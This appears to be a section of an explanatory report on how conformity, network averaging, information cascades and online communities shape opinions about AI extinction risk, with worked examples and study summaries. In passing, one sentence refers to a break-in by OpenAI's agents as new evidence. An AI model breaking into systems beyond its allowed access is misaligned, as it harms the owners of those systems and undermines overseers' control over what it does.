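Researchers dispute Noelle-Neumann's idea that fear of isolation drives the spiral, according to Montgomery College's *Spiral of Silence*. The effect is also fairly weak on average. Jörg Matthes and colleagues pooled 66 studies in 2018 and found a correlation of only about 0.1 between seeing one's opinion as popular and being willing to express it, though the link was stronger in conversations with family, friends and neighbours. Heterodox Academy notes that people vary in how readily they censor themselves, and Noelle-Neumann's theory allows for a hard core who speak up whatever others think. On AI, this hard core probably includes both committed campaigners and scoffers, so the opinions Dana hears may be more extreme than the ones people hold.

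People who think extinction is likely may seldom mention it. In Jain's poll, most voters who thought so left AI out of their top two issues, and people don't talk much about issues that are low on their list. They could therefore stay silent even if they didn't fear isolation.

### What people think others think about AI

No published survey seems to ask Americans how many of their fellow citizens fear a catastrophe from AI or want the government to regulate it. Pollsters have often asked people for their own views on both subjects. To measure what people think others believe, they would only need to add a question such as "Out of 100 Americans, how many do you think would agree?"

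The closest evidence on how well people judge others' worry about AI comes from studies that asked them to guess how many others use it. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), students at an elite college overestimated how many of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, guessing about 65%. Participants in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) underestimated how many Americans used chatbots to write messages, guessing about 42%, and thought their friends, relatives and close colleagues used them even less. Because the errors went in both directions, it isn't safe to assume that people would underestimate others' worry about AI.

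Climate policy is the closest well-measured case. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022), Gregg Sparkman and colleagues found that 80–90% of Americans underestimated public concern about climate change and support for major climate policies. One of the researchers told Scientific American, in *Climate Change Actions Are Far More Popular Than People in U.S. Realize*, that the gap was bigger than they had expected. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) used a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries as their benchmark, so the finding extends well beyond the United States. In *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations*, Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025) asked about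 20 proposals, such as reviews of new laws' long-term effects on people. They name advanced AI as a threat to future generations, but none of the proposals is about AI.

| What people supported | Actual share | Average guess | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major climate policies (US) | 66–80% | 37–43% | Sparkman and colleagues |
| Giving 1% of their income to climate action (125 countries) | 69% | 43% | Powdthavee and Geiger |
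| Proposals to protect future generations (US) | 70–87% | About 41% | Law and colleagues |

These gaps may be somewhat overstated. Law and colleagues used a six-point scale with no neutral answer and counted "somewhat support" as support, while people guessing the share of supporters may think only of firm ones. People may also exaggerate their own willingness to give up income, so the guess of 43% could be closer to the share who would actually do so. Unsure people also tend to guess near 50%, but that can't fully explain the gaps, because the average guesses are below 50% and many respondents evidently mistook a majority for a minority.

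Law and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to blame government inaction on weak public support than on a failing political system. The same reasoning could apply to AI, which most Americans want regulated more. But climate change had been in the news for decades when researchers ran these surveys, whereas many people formed their views on AI recently. Journalists covering polls in autumn 2026 also repeatedly reported that most Americans see AI as a risk to humanity. Their readers might now estimate that share correctly or overestimate it.

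Researchers disagree about how much it helps to correct such errors. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) states that revealing what people privately believe changes behaviour rapidly. Powdthavee and Geiger call the evidence mixed for climate action and say that corrections work best where the gap is large. Law and colleagues randomly assigned 796 Americans to see or not see bar graphs of the true levels of support, and those who saw the graphs became more supportive. They answered right after seeing the graphs, so the effect may fade. People who see such a correction learn what the public thinks, but not whether the policy is wise. If pollsters told Dana that most Americans think AI could get out of control, she might worry more without learning anything about AI.

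### Why friends think alike

There is little direct evidence on how conversation affects attitudes to AI. Brewer and colleagues measured how often people talked about technology, which doesn't show what their friends believed or whether anyone was persuaded. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares surveyed people who had listened to a conversation, not people who had argued with friends. In their textbook *Social Psychology*, Myers and Twenge report more generally that talk among like-minded people tends to strengthen their existing attitudes.

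A survey could find that alarmed people tend to have alarmed friends even if alarm does not spread between them, because people choose friends who resemble them and friends see the same news. Suppose that half the population follows technology news, and that 60% of these followers are alarmed about AI, compared with 20% of everyone else. Suppose also that people in each group have friends only within that group, and that friends never discuss AI. A person with an alarmed friend then has a 50% chance of being alarmed, compared with 33% for a person with a calm friend. A careless analyst would mistake this 17-point difference for influence between friends.

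Studies can greatly overestimate how much friends influence each other. Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher showed in 2008 that a common method for detecting influence among friends also made acne, headaches and height seem contagious. In 2009, Sinan Aral and colleagues studied how users of an instant messaging network adopted a new service, and found that similarity between friends accounted for more than half of what had looked like contagion.

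Demographic similarity seems to make friends only slightly more alike in their concern about AI, though other similarities may matter more. In a study by Clearer Thinking, a model based mostly on demographic characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in how concerned people were about AI. Among pairs of friends who were identical in all of those characteristics but otherwise no more alike than strangers, concern scores would have a correlation of only about 0.08. Political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern in that study, but this may have changed, given the gap between the parties in autumn 2026. Friends also tend to share jobs, temperaments and reading habits, which such a model may leave out.

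Surveying friends several times would help to show whose view changed first, but news coverage could still change both friends' views at slightly different times. Random assignment is more reliable. Some universities assign first-year roommates at random, so a researcher could survey students about AI before they arrive and again in the spring. If students with an alarmed roommate became more alarmed than students with a calm one, choosing similar company could not explain the difference.

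### Whether it is reasonable to rely on peers

It is reasonable for Dana to rely on her friends. She can't evaluate research on AI in an evening, and the experts disagree. Her friends aren't selling an AI product or running for office. They can tell her that she has misread the article or that its author has predicted disaster before. Most claims that the world is about to end have been false, so friends who laugh at all of them will usually be right.

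The case against relying on friends' views is that they can't check the claim either. By Bayes' rule, how far their alarm should move Dana depends on where they got it. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and thinks a friend who looks into the matter would become alarmed 60% of the time if the danger is real and 30% of the time if it isn't. One alarmed friend should double her odds, raising her estimate to about 18%. If all five friends had looked into it independently and become alarmed, her odds should double five times, raising it to about 78%. If they all got their alarm from the same podcast, the five together are about as much evidence as one, and her estimate should stay near 18%. It would be hard for her to tell which had happened from a chat full of worried messages.

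Similar friends are also more likely to have heard the same podcast. If Festinger and Turner are right, people find agreement most convincing when it comes from those most like themselves, who are the least likely to know something different. An acquaintance with a different job and different politics would often be a better check, but Dana may discount his opinion because she doesn't see him as part of her group. Normative influence makes her friends' agreement even less informative, since she can't tell which of them are saying what they think.

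It seems reasonable for Dana to rely on her friends to catch obvious mistakes, but much less reasonable to base her estimate of the risk on their mood. She can do better by asking them why they are or aren't worried and where they got their reasons. She could tell from their answers whether the five of them formed their opinions independently or got them from the same source, and she might learn of an argument she can look up herself.

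## How opinions combine across a network

Each of the friends in Dana's group chat has other friends, and opinions about AI spread through all of them. Researchers model this by choosing a rule for how people change their opinions after hearing from others, applying it many times, and seeing what opinions people end up with. The models are crude, but they help show when talking makes people more accurate and when it only makes them agree.

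### Three people who average

The standard rule comes from the American statistician Morris DeGroot. In 1974, according to *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014), he applied the established theory of Markov processes to social influence. In each round, everyone's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinions from the round before, usually including their own:

x(t+1) = W x(t)

Here x(t) is the list of everyone's opinions after t rounds, and W is a table of how much each person trusts each of the others. Each row of W sums to 1, and the weights never change.

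Suppose Ann puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%, Ben at 20% and Cara at 80%. Ann and Ben each give half of their trust to their own view and a quarter to each of the others. Cara gives 90% to her own view.

| | Trust in Ann | Trust in Ben | Trust in Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cara | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

After one round, Ann's estimate is 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 27.5%. Repeating the calculation for everyone makes the three estimates converge.

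| Round | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 31.3% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 39.9% | 40.8% | 68.9% |
| 5 | 55.1% | 55.1% | 63.0% |
| 10 | 60.1% | 60.1% | 61.0% |

The final figure can be calculated directly from each person's influence. A person's influence is the sum of the influence of everyone who listens to them, each multiplied by the trust that listener gives them. Ann and Ben are in identical positions, so they have the same influence, a, while Cara has influence c. Then a = 0.5a + 0.25a + 0.05c, which makes c five times a. Since influence adds up to 1, Ann and Ben have 1/7 each and Cara has 5/7. Weighting their first estimates by influence gives a consensus of 5/7 + 20/7 + (5 × 80)/7, or about 61%, whereas the plain average is 35%.

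Cara gets her influence by giving little weight to the others' opinions. Ann and Ben trust her no more than they trust each other. If she gave her own opinion a weight of 0.5 and the others' 0.25 each, all three would have an influence of 1/3 and the group would settle at 35%. If Ann were the stubborn one instead, it would settle at about 18%.

Whether 61% is an improvement depends on the right answer. Suppose someone with all the available evidence would say 40%. For any group, the following holds exactly:

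squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance of members from the group's average. At the start, the members' average squared error is 1,075 and diversity is 1,050, so the group's squared error is 25 and its average is 5 points off. At the end, diversity is zero, and the members and their average all have a squared error of about 429, which puts them about 21 points off. The typical member has become more accurate, but the group's average has become less accurate. If the right answer were 10%, Ann and Ben would have started 5 and 10 points off and ended about 51 points off.

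### When a large group gets it right

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when people who follow DeGroot's rule reach the truth. In their model, each person's first opinion is the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and have a mean of zero, so the average of enough first opinions would be very close to the truth. Golub and Jackson proved that the opinions a society settles on get closer and closer to the truth as it grows if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero.

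This is because the error of a person with lasting influence never cancels out. If everyone's first opinion has the same error variance σ², the variance of the consensus is σ² × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²), where s is each person's influence. With equal influence, this is σ²/n, which shrinks as the group grows. For Ann, Ben and Cara, the variance is 27σ²/49, so their consensus is only about as reliable as the plain average of 1.8 people's first opinions.

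Popularity can give someone this kind of influence. When attention is mutual and people weigh everyone they listen to equally, a person's influence is proportional to the number of people they are connected to. Suppose a podcast host exchanges views with a million listeners, each of whom considers only his opinion and their own. His influence is then about one third, and it stays about the same if another million listeners join. Real hosts rarely listen to their whole audience, and if this host listened to none of them, they would all eventually adopt his opinion.

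Golub and Jackson also show that a small group can mislead a society of any size if everyone else gives it at least some minimum share of attention, even indirectly. In their example, the group starts out wrong while everyone else is right, and after one round everyone else has moved towards the error. Even if the group listened enough for the others to correct it, it could then bring them only part of the way back to the truth. They found no link between how fast a society agrees and whether it agrees on the truth.

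The condition for accuracy probably fails for AI risk, because a few company heads, a few famous scientists and the president get attention from most of the country. But people don't necessarily trust those they listen to. DeGroot's rule also has no negative weights, so it can't represent a Democrat who becomes more worried because Trump says there is nothing to worry about.

The model also assumes that everyone starts with an opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) drops this assumption and finds that the outcome may reflect only a fraction of the information people had. In effect, people without a view adopt that of the nearest person who has one, and an opinion has more influence if it reaches a large, well-connected part of the network first. This version may suit AI risk better, since Rethink Priorities suspected that many people had no view on it until a pollster asked.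 The first friend to mention extinction could then have far more influence than her knowledge justifies.

### Hearing one source several times

People who average their friends' opinions can count the same information more than once. Suppose five friends would each put the risk at 10% on their own. Four of them hear a podcast whose host says 50%, and each moves halfway toward that figure, to 30%. The fifth friend then averages all five opinions and gets 26%. She has given the podcast 40% of the weight without hearing it. If she had known where the others' views came from and counted the host once, as a sixth opinion, she would have got about 17%. The host may deserve extra weight if he knows more than her friends do, but not because several of them listened to him.

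Golub and Jackson cite experiments by Choi, Gale and Kariv in which people had trouble judging repeated information even in networks of three. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) finds that when the truth itself changes, friends' current estimates share old information, and people need a sophisticated way to adjust for it. AI risk changes as companies build new systems and safeguards, so an opinion that keeps circulating may be about systems that are two years old.

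Averaging can also make people move too little. Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 10%, and each then finds different, independent evidence that raises their estimate to 20%. If they average, they stay at 20%. By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 2.25, so together they justify about 36%. People who exchange only numbers can't tell whether they should go beyond 20% because their evidence is independent, or stay there because it came from the same article.

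### Copying choices without hearing reasons

An information cascade begins when people rationally ignore their own information and copy those who chose before them. Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models of this in 1992. People choose one after another between two options, such as signing a petition or not. Each person has a private clue and sees the earlier choices, but not the clues behind them.

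Suppose each clue is right 70% of the time, and that people follow their own clue when the evidence is balanced. If the first two people choose the same option, the third should copy them whatever her own clue suggests, because two clues outweigh one. Her choice then tells the fourth person nothing new, so he and everyone after him should also copy the first two. The first two are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise their choices cancel out, and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the group settles on the wrong choice is 0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%, however many people follow. If 101 people had instead voted secretly on their own clues, the majority would have been wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

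The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI listed its signatories but gave no argument, so it could have produced a cascade, in which people sign because others have. A scientist who signed because Hinton and Bengio had would have added little evidence about the risk. It is unclear how many signed for that reason, and many had worked on AI for years and may have formed their own views. But the number of signatures could still overstate the number of independent judgements.

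*Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) studies people who make the cruder mistake of treating every earlier choice as independent. The first few people then have far too much influence, and people are more likely to settle on a wrong answer when they can observe more of the people who chose before them. In an experiment, observing others improved people's accuracy twice as much in sparser networks as in denser ones.

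### When groups stay divided

DeGroot's rule predicts that everyone in a connected network will eventually agree, except in a few special networks where opinions swing back and forth forever. Americans still disagree about AI risk, and the gap between the parties was wider in most polls from the autumn of 2026. Bounded confidence models, in which people average only with those whose opinions are close enough to their own, can produce lasting division.

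Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara start at 5%, 20% and 80%, and in each round they average their own opinion equally with those of anyone within 25 points. Ann and Ben meet at 12.5%, and Cara stays at 80% permanently. If the limit is 65 points instead, Ann and Cara still ignore each other at first, but both listen to Ben. After one round Ann is at 12.5%, Ben at 35% and Cara at 50%. All three are now within the limit, so in the next round they agree on 32.5%. Whether the group splits can therefore depend on whether it has someone in the middle.

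The evidence that people discount distant opinions is mixed. *Crowd control*, an experiment on estimating large quantities, found that people gave others' estimates more weight when those estimates were further from their own, though the paper cites two studies that found the opposite at large distances. People may be less open to a distant view on a subject that divides the parties than to a distant estimate of a quantity, since few have any loyalty to such an estimate.

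A lasting gap could also come from people rarely talking to the other side. If each of two equal camps gave the other's opinion only 1% of the weight in every round of averaging, the gap would shrink by 2% a round and take about 34 rounds to halve. If people had one serious conversation about AI a month, that would take almost three years, and new events could widen the gap again before then. Researchers can't tell from one set of polls whether the camps are averaging slowly or refusing to listen to each other.

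### Whether a group can share too much

If listening to others causes so many errors, a group might do better by communicating less. In his 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who were choosing between two options and could see some of their colleagues' results. In some settings, the community was more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results, but it also took longer to reach a conclusion.

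Suppose doctors know that an old treatment works for 50% of patients, but don't know that a new one works for 51%. A trial of the new treatment on 1,000 patients has about a one-in-four chance of a success rate below 50%. If every doctor hears of a few unlucky trials at once, they may all go back to the old treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. In a sparser network, some doctors don't hear the bad news and keep trying the new treatment, and their results eventually reach the others. *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020) quotes the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg's explanation that larger, less connected networks are "better insulated against misleading results".

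Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) found that this benefit depends on the model's settings and appears mainly when the better option is hard to identify. If the new treatment worked for 60% of patients, a trial of 1,000 would almost never make it look worse than the old one, and sharing every result would only help researchers settle on the new one sooner.

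The model describes people who produce evidence. It could apply to research groups testing different ways to keep AI under control, where an early failure might lead everyone to abandon a promising method. It gives little reason to keep the public from talking, because most people run no experiments, and someone who misses a misleading report won't be collecting the data that would correct it.

### Two experiments with different conclusions

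Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12. The students answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between estimates, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's individual estimates for another two, and no information about the others' answers for the remaining two. They earned money for accurate estimates but not for agreeing with each other.

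Students' estimates converged when they could see each other's answers, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. On average, enclosing it took about one more estimate on each side of the middle than in groups that saw no answers. Students who had seen the others' answers still became more confident in their own. A government that consulted 12 advisers after they had conferred could therefore get a wrong figure that they closely agreed on and had become more confident in.

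*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reached a more favourable conclusion from an experiment with 1,360 people recruited online. Of these, 1,040 were placed in 26 networks of 40 people, and the other 320 worked alone as controls. Half the networks were decentralised, with everyone having the same number of connections. The other half were centralised, with one randomly chosen person having far more connections than anyone else. Participants estimated things like the calories in a plate of food. Those in networks then twice saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and could revise their own.

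| Change from first to third estimate | Decentralised networks | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of estimates | −43% | −3% |
| Average individual error | −23% | −3% |
| Error of the group's median | −12% | No significant change |
| Error of the group's mean | −10% | No significant change |

The mean improved because people with better first estimates changed them less, even after allowing for how far they were from their neighbours, and others moved towards them. These people were stubborn like Cara, but this helped because they were closer to the truth. In centralised networks, the error of the group's mean fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate pulled towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled away.

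Decentralisation can't explain why the two studies disagree, because the students in Zurich also had equal positions, with everyone in a group seeing the same information. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) uses simulations to argue that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement reliably. He has a stake in this explanation, but Lorenz and colleagues give it some support in a footnote to the original paper, where they report that the group's error declined slightly, especially when students saw the average.

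The studies also use different measures of success. In Zurich, diversity fell and the group's error did not rise, so the identity above implies that the average individual became more accurate. Becker cites a later reanalysis of the data that found this improvement. Lorenz and colleagues cared more about what an outsider could learn from the group, and by that standard the loss of diversity was harmful. Both conclusions are defensible, but the phrase "without improving accuracy" describes the Zurich results fairly only if it refers to the group as a whole.

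The slight improvement in Zurich may also have depended on the choice of questions. Most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high. On the question about murders, the correct answer was 198 and the average first guess was 838, while the geometric mean, which limits the effect of huge guesses, was 174. Seeing a high average pulled low guessers up towards the truth. If the typical guess had started too high, seeing the average would have moved it further from the truth. This concern applies less to Becker and colleagues' results, because seven of their 13 trials used percentage questions, whose answers had no systematic skew.

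Decentralised networks do not always have the advantage. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including these two, in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. Decentralised influence worked better when first estimates were spread fairly evenly around the middle, but centralised influence worked better when a few were extremely high. Those extreme guesses distort a plain average, and a central person picked at random is unlikely to have made one. People do not become influential voices on AI at random, so this is a weak argument for leaving the subject to a few famous people.

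### What carries over to AI risk

Participants in these experiments had some basis for judging their own ability. Someone who estimates the calories in a meal has seen food labels before, which may be why the more accurate people were harder to sway. Nobody has had such feedback on predictions of human extinction, and scoring forecasts of nearer events is only a partial substitute. At Harvard, most of the self-described experts left their estimates unchanged after Soares's talk. They may have known more than the rest of the audience, or they may have committed to a view years earlier. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) shows that influence improves a group's estimate when its more accurate members are harder to sway, and worsens it when they are easier to sway. Nobody knows whether the more accurate people are harder or easier to sway on AI risk.

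A steady supply of new evidence would help counter the influence of any one person. *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (2019) cites a model by Jadbabaie and colleagues in which such a supply is enough to overcome that influence if the network is connected. AI produces new evidence, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents, but this evidence bears only indirectly on extinction, and most people got it from the same few reports.

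Shared sources also limit how much a large crowd can know. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of the average of n people is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second part vanishes as the crowd grows, but the first does not. The average of any crowd is therefore no more accurate than the average of 1/ρ independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, that is five people, whether the crowd has a thousand members or 300 million. The 0.2 is only an illustration, since nobody can measure the errors in people's opinions about extinction. But the size of the country adds little evidence that the 63% of Americans who call the risk at least moderate are right. Discussion doesn't remove a shared error either. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people in a biased crowd who see one another's answers move towards the common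 ones and cluster more tightly around the wrong value.

It isn't clear how to summarise what a crowd believes about AI risk. Suppose 90 people put the risk of extinction at 1% and ten put it at 80%. The median is 1%, the geometric mean is about 1.5% and the plain average is 8.9%. Lorenz and colleagues found that the geometric mean worked best for their questions, but they could check estimates against known answers, such as the number of murders. No one can check estimates of extinction risk this way, and the best summary for murder counts may not be the best for probabilities.

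Talking may still help if people exchange reasons as well as numbers. Becker cites a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues in which small groups that talked gave more accurate estimates than large crowds that had not. However, he calls the evidence comparing talking with exchanging numbers inconsistent. Dana's friends could also each write down an estimate before anyone speaks. This would stop them from copying whoever speaks first, but it would not correct an error they all share.

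## How online communities form and defend views on AI risk

Dana's friends discussed one alarming article and went back to their usual subjects. Members of some online communities have discussed AI every day for years and developed their own authorities, vocabulary and rules of argument.

### How a stream of posts becomes a shared view

A community's opinions depend first on who joins. LessWrong's *Surveys* lists censuses of the site's users since 2009. Of the 279 people who took the 2024 census, more than half worked or studied in computing. 22% had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Eliezer Yudkowsky published online to promote his ideas about clear thinking, and another 17% through the blogs of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist in the same movement. Many newcomers therefore probably liked the community's way of thinking before they read anything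 there about AI.

Votes affect which posts readers see. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave a single upvote to randomly selected new comments on a news site. Those comments ended up with scores about 25% higher on average than comments the researchers had left alone. A single downvote had no lasting effect, because other users corrected it. A post that happens to please its first few readers can therefore gain an advantage unrelated to its quality.

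Nobody can read everything on a busy forum, so members learn whose judgement to trust. If an author has been right about several things readers could check, they can reasonably give some weight to the author's views on things they can't. But when thousands of readers trust the same few authors, they tend to adopt the same mistakes.

A community's standard terms can also influence opinion. Members of several AI communities ask one another for their "p(doom)", their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, and usually expect a percentage. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...*, mentions a 2023 survey in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X". A community that always asks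 for percentages may therefore get much higher estimates than it would with another format.

A community's average view can shift as people leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 people join, and 30 of them think AI is the most important problem. Five years later, 60% of those 30 are still active, but only 30% of the other 70 are. The community now has 18 members who put AI first and 21 who don't, so the share who put AI first has risen from 30% to 46%.

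### LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, after writing about reasoning and AI on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. He already believed that a machine far more intelligent than humans could destroy humanity unless researchers learned to give it the right goals. Most regular contributors now take that danger seriously, but their estimates of its probability range from a few per cent to near certainty.

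Members of the site are expected to say how confident they are, explain what would change their minds and answer the best version of an opposing argument. Readers vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it, so they can reward a well-argued comment they think is wrong. But votes from members with high scores count for more, which gives established members more influence over what newcomers see.

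Members also write often about conformity. LessWrong's *Social Reality* page defines the term as "that which exists, proportional to how much people believe in it", and lists dozens of posts on group belief, including one on Asch's line experiments. Knowing about conformity doesn't prevent it, but a dissenter there can raise the subject without seeming rude.

Effective altruism began around 2010, mainly among philosophers at Oxford and charity researchers in the United States, and early members mostly cared about global poverty. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, runs the movement's forum, where the rules of argument resemble LessWrong's but opinion about AI is more mixed. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the movement's regular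 survey first included them.

*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, based on about 1,850 respondents, found that engagement was by far the strongest predictor of members' priorities. When asked how they would divide resources between causes, respondents who considered themselves highly engaged gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, which mainly aim to protect the far future and include reducing existential risk. Other respondents gave these causes 29.7%. Highly engaged respondents gave 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term, while others gave 45.8%.

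Spending time in the movement may persuade people that the far future matters more. People who already think so may also become more involved, because many of the movement's jobs and grants are in that area, while people who disagree may drift away. The survey can't separate these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to follow the same newcomers for several years, including those who leave.

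Survey results also differ on what committed members believe. AE Studio, a technology company that does AI safety research, surveyed people who spent more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes and found them lukewarm about longtermism. Someone involved in a different survey objected, in a comment on AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, that theirs had reached more highly engaged members and found that they favoured longtermist causes. Both surveys relied on volunteers, so the difference may come from who chose to reply.

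### Accelerationists and r/singularity

Effective accelerationism, often shortened to e/acc, began in 2022 among pseudonymous users of Twitter, now X. The name is a parody of effective altruism. The movement's best-known founder posted as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist with a computer hardware company. Many accelerationists fear stagnation or government control of AI more than they fear AI. The investor Marc Andreessen took similar ideas to a wider audience in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023).

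The movement has no forum of its own and no membership list, and nobody seems to have surveyed it systematically. Its supporters argue largely by the norms of X, where short posts and jokes spread furthest. They call their opponents "doomers" or "decels" (short for "decelerationists").

The subreddit r/singularity dates from Reddit's early years and has several million members, far more than LessWrong. It is named after a hypothetical point when machines improve themselves so quickly that nobody can predict what follows. Most posts are about new AI models and when AI will match humans at most work. Many members look forward to cures for disease and an end to compulsory work, while others expect mass unemployment or extinction. Every Reddit vote counts the same, and users have only one kind of vote, so a low score may mean that a comment is poor or merely unpopular.

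Some enthusiasts thought r/singularity had become too gloomy and moved to r/accelerate, whose moderators ban people who want to slow AI down. This can make both communities more uniform, because the original group loses some of its optimists and the new one excludes their critics.

### How soon anyone asks for evidence

Popular claims may become accepted before anyone checks them. In *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) looked for signs of this in two subreddits about AI agents. Members of r/openclaw mostly discuss how to install and repair OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent carry out tasks on a person's computer. Members of r/moltbook discuss Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, and speculate more freely.

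Shi and DiFranzo collected 448 threads from r/moltbook and 417 from r/openclaw, all posted from 1 January to 6 February 2026. They called a thread highly visible if its score was in the top quarter for its subreddit. Software then searched the comments for signs of verification, such as a web link or the words "source", "evidence" or "I checked", and recorded how long after the post the first sign appeared.

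Among r/moltbook threads that contained a verification comment, the median delay before the first one was 4.2 hours for popular threads and about 20 minutes for the rest. The abstract describes verification in popular discussions as "significantly delayed or entirely absent", although popular threads were about twice as likely to contain a check at all (33% compared with 16%). Shi and DiFranzo also report the share of first checks made within one, six and 24 hours. Multiplying those shares by 33% for popular threads and 16% for the rest gives the proportion of all threads in each group that had a check by each point.

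| Time since the post | Popular threads | Other threads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9% | 12% |
| 6 hours | 19% | 14% |
| 24 hours | 27% | 15% |
| End of the study | 33% | 16% |

After an hour, popular threads were about as likely as others to contain a check, and the three-point difference could easily be chance. After a day, they were clearly more likely to contain one. The long median delay in popular threads probably arises because they keep attracting comments. In quiet threads, people check a claim early or not at all, and unchecked threads don't count towards the median.

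The measurements have other weaknesses. A thread needed a score of only 6 in r/moltbook, or 3 in r/openclaw, to count as highly visible, and threads had about two comments on average. The word "source" also appears in "open source", which describes OpenClaw itself. The median delay in r/openclaw was 0.00 hours, or less than 20 seconds. Hardly anyone can check a claim that quickly, so many of those matches were probably automatic replies or links the posters added themselves. Scores were taken at the end of the study, so a thread could have become popular because someone had posted good evidence in it.

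Shi and DiFranzo use "narrative lock-in" to describe early claims hardening into shared belief before anyone asks for evidence. They did not measure what readers believed, and they say they can't show that popularity causes delay. Their worry is still reasonable, because other research has found that false claims can keep influencing people after a correction. They propose a much more direct test, which would show people the same claim with a high or low score and with evidence that appears early, late or never.

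### Bubbles and echo chambers

Critics often call these communities echo chambers, but the term can refer to two different problems. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes them in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020). He defines an epistemic bubble as a network that leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident. He defines an echo chamber as a community whose members have learned to distrust outsiders in advance and to place great trust in one another. To belong to an echo chamber, members must share its core beliefs, which include reasons for that distrust.

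The remedies differ too. Someone in a bubble may change her mind when she hears a good argument she had missed, but members of an echo chamber have already heard that critics are dishonest or foolish, so criticism can confirm what they expected.

Agreement within either kind of group is weaker evidence than it seems. Nguyen gives the example of a man who believes in the Paleo diet and picks advisers because they believe in it too. Their agreement is almost no evidence for the diet, even if each of them reached the belief independently, because he chose them for it. Similarly, if someone joins a forum because its members fear AI, their agreement shouldn't make that person much more confident that AI is dangerous.

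Nguyen also describes "cognitive islands", subjects on which no test can show who the real experts are. He suggests morality and art as possible examples. On such subjects, people can build an echo chamber in good faith by trusting whoever seems wise according to their existing views. Human extinction from AI is nearly such a subject. Whether people start out worried or calm about it, they will tend to think that experts who share their attitude have better judgement.

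### The charge against the safety communities

Critics say that people in LessWrong and effective altruism hold extreme views on AI because they defer to a few leaders and depend on the same donors. These communities' risk estimates are certainly high. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) asked roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been, for each of two reasons. The 44 who replied gave a median of 20% for too little technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. In February 2026, the organisers of a small invitation-only meeting on existential risk surveyed attendees beforehand. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

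All three figures are far above the 5% median among AI researchers in 2023. But Bensinger's questions covered bad futures in which humanity survives, so his results are not directly comparable with that 5%. People also choose to work on AI risk because they think the danger is large, which would raise the average estimate even if nobody deferred to anyone else.

Deference may still explain some of the gap. Bensinger suggested that respondents might have anchored on a recent forum discussion, or wanted to please him because they knew he thought the risk was high. One commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* found it hard to square the answers with earlier surveys and suspected that something set this one apart. A critic of the 2026 meeting complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their outlook and had recommended memos by influential members before polling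 attendees. An organiser replied that attendees themselves had upvoted many of those memos, and that many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading any.

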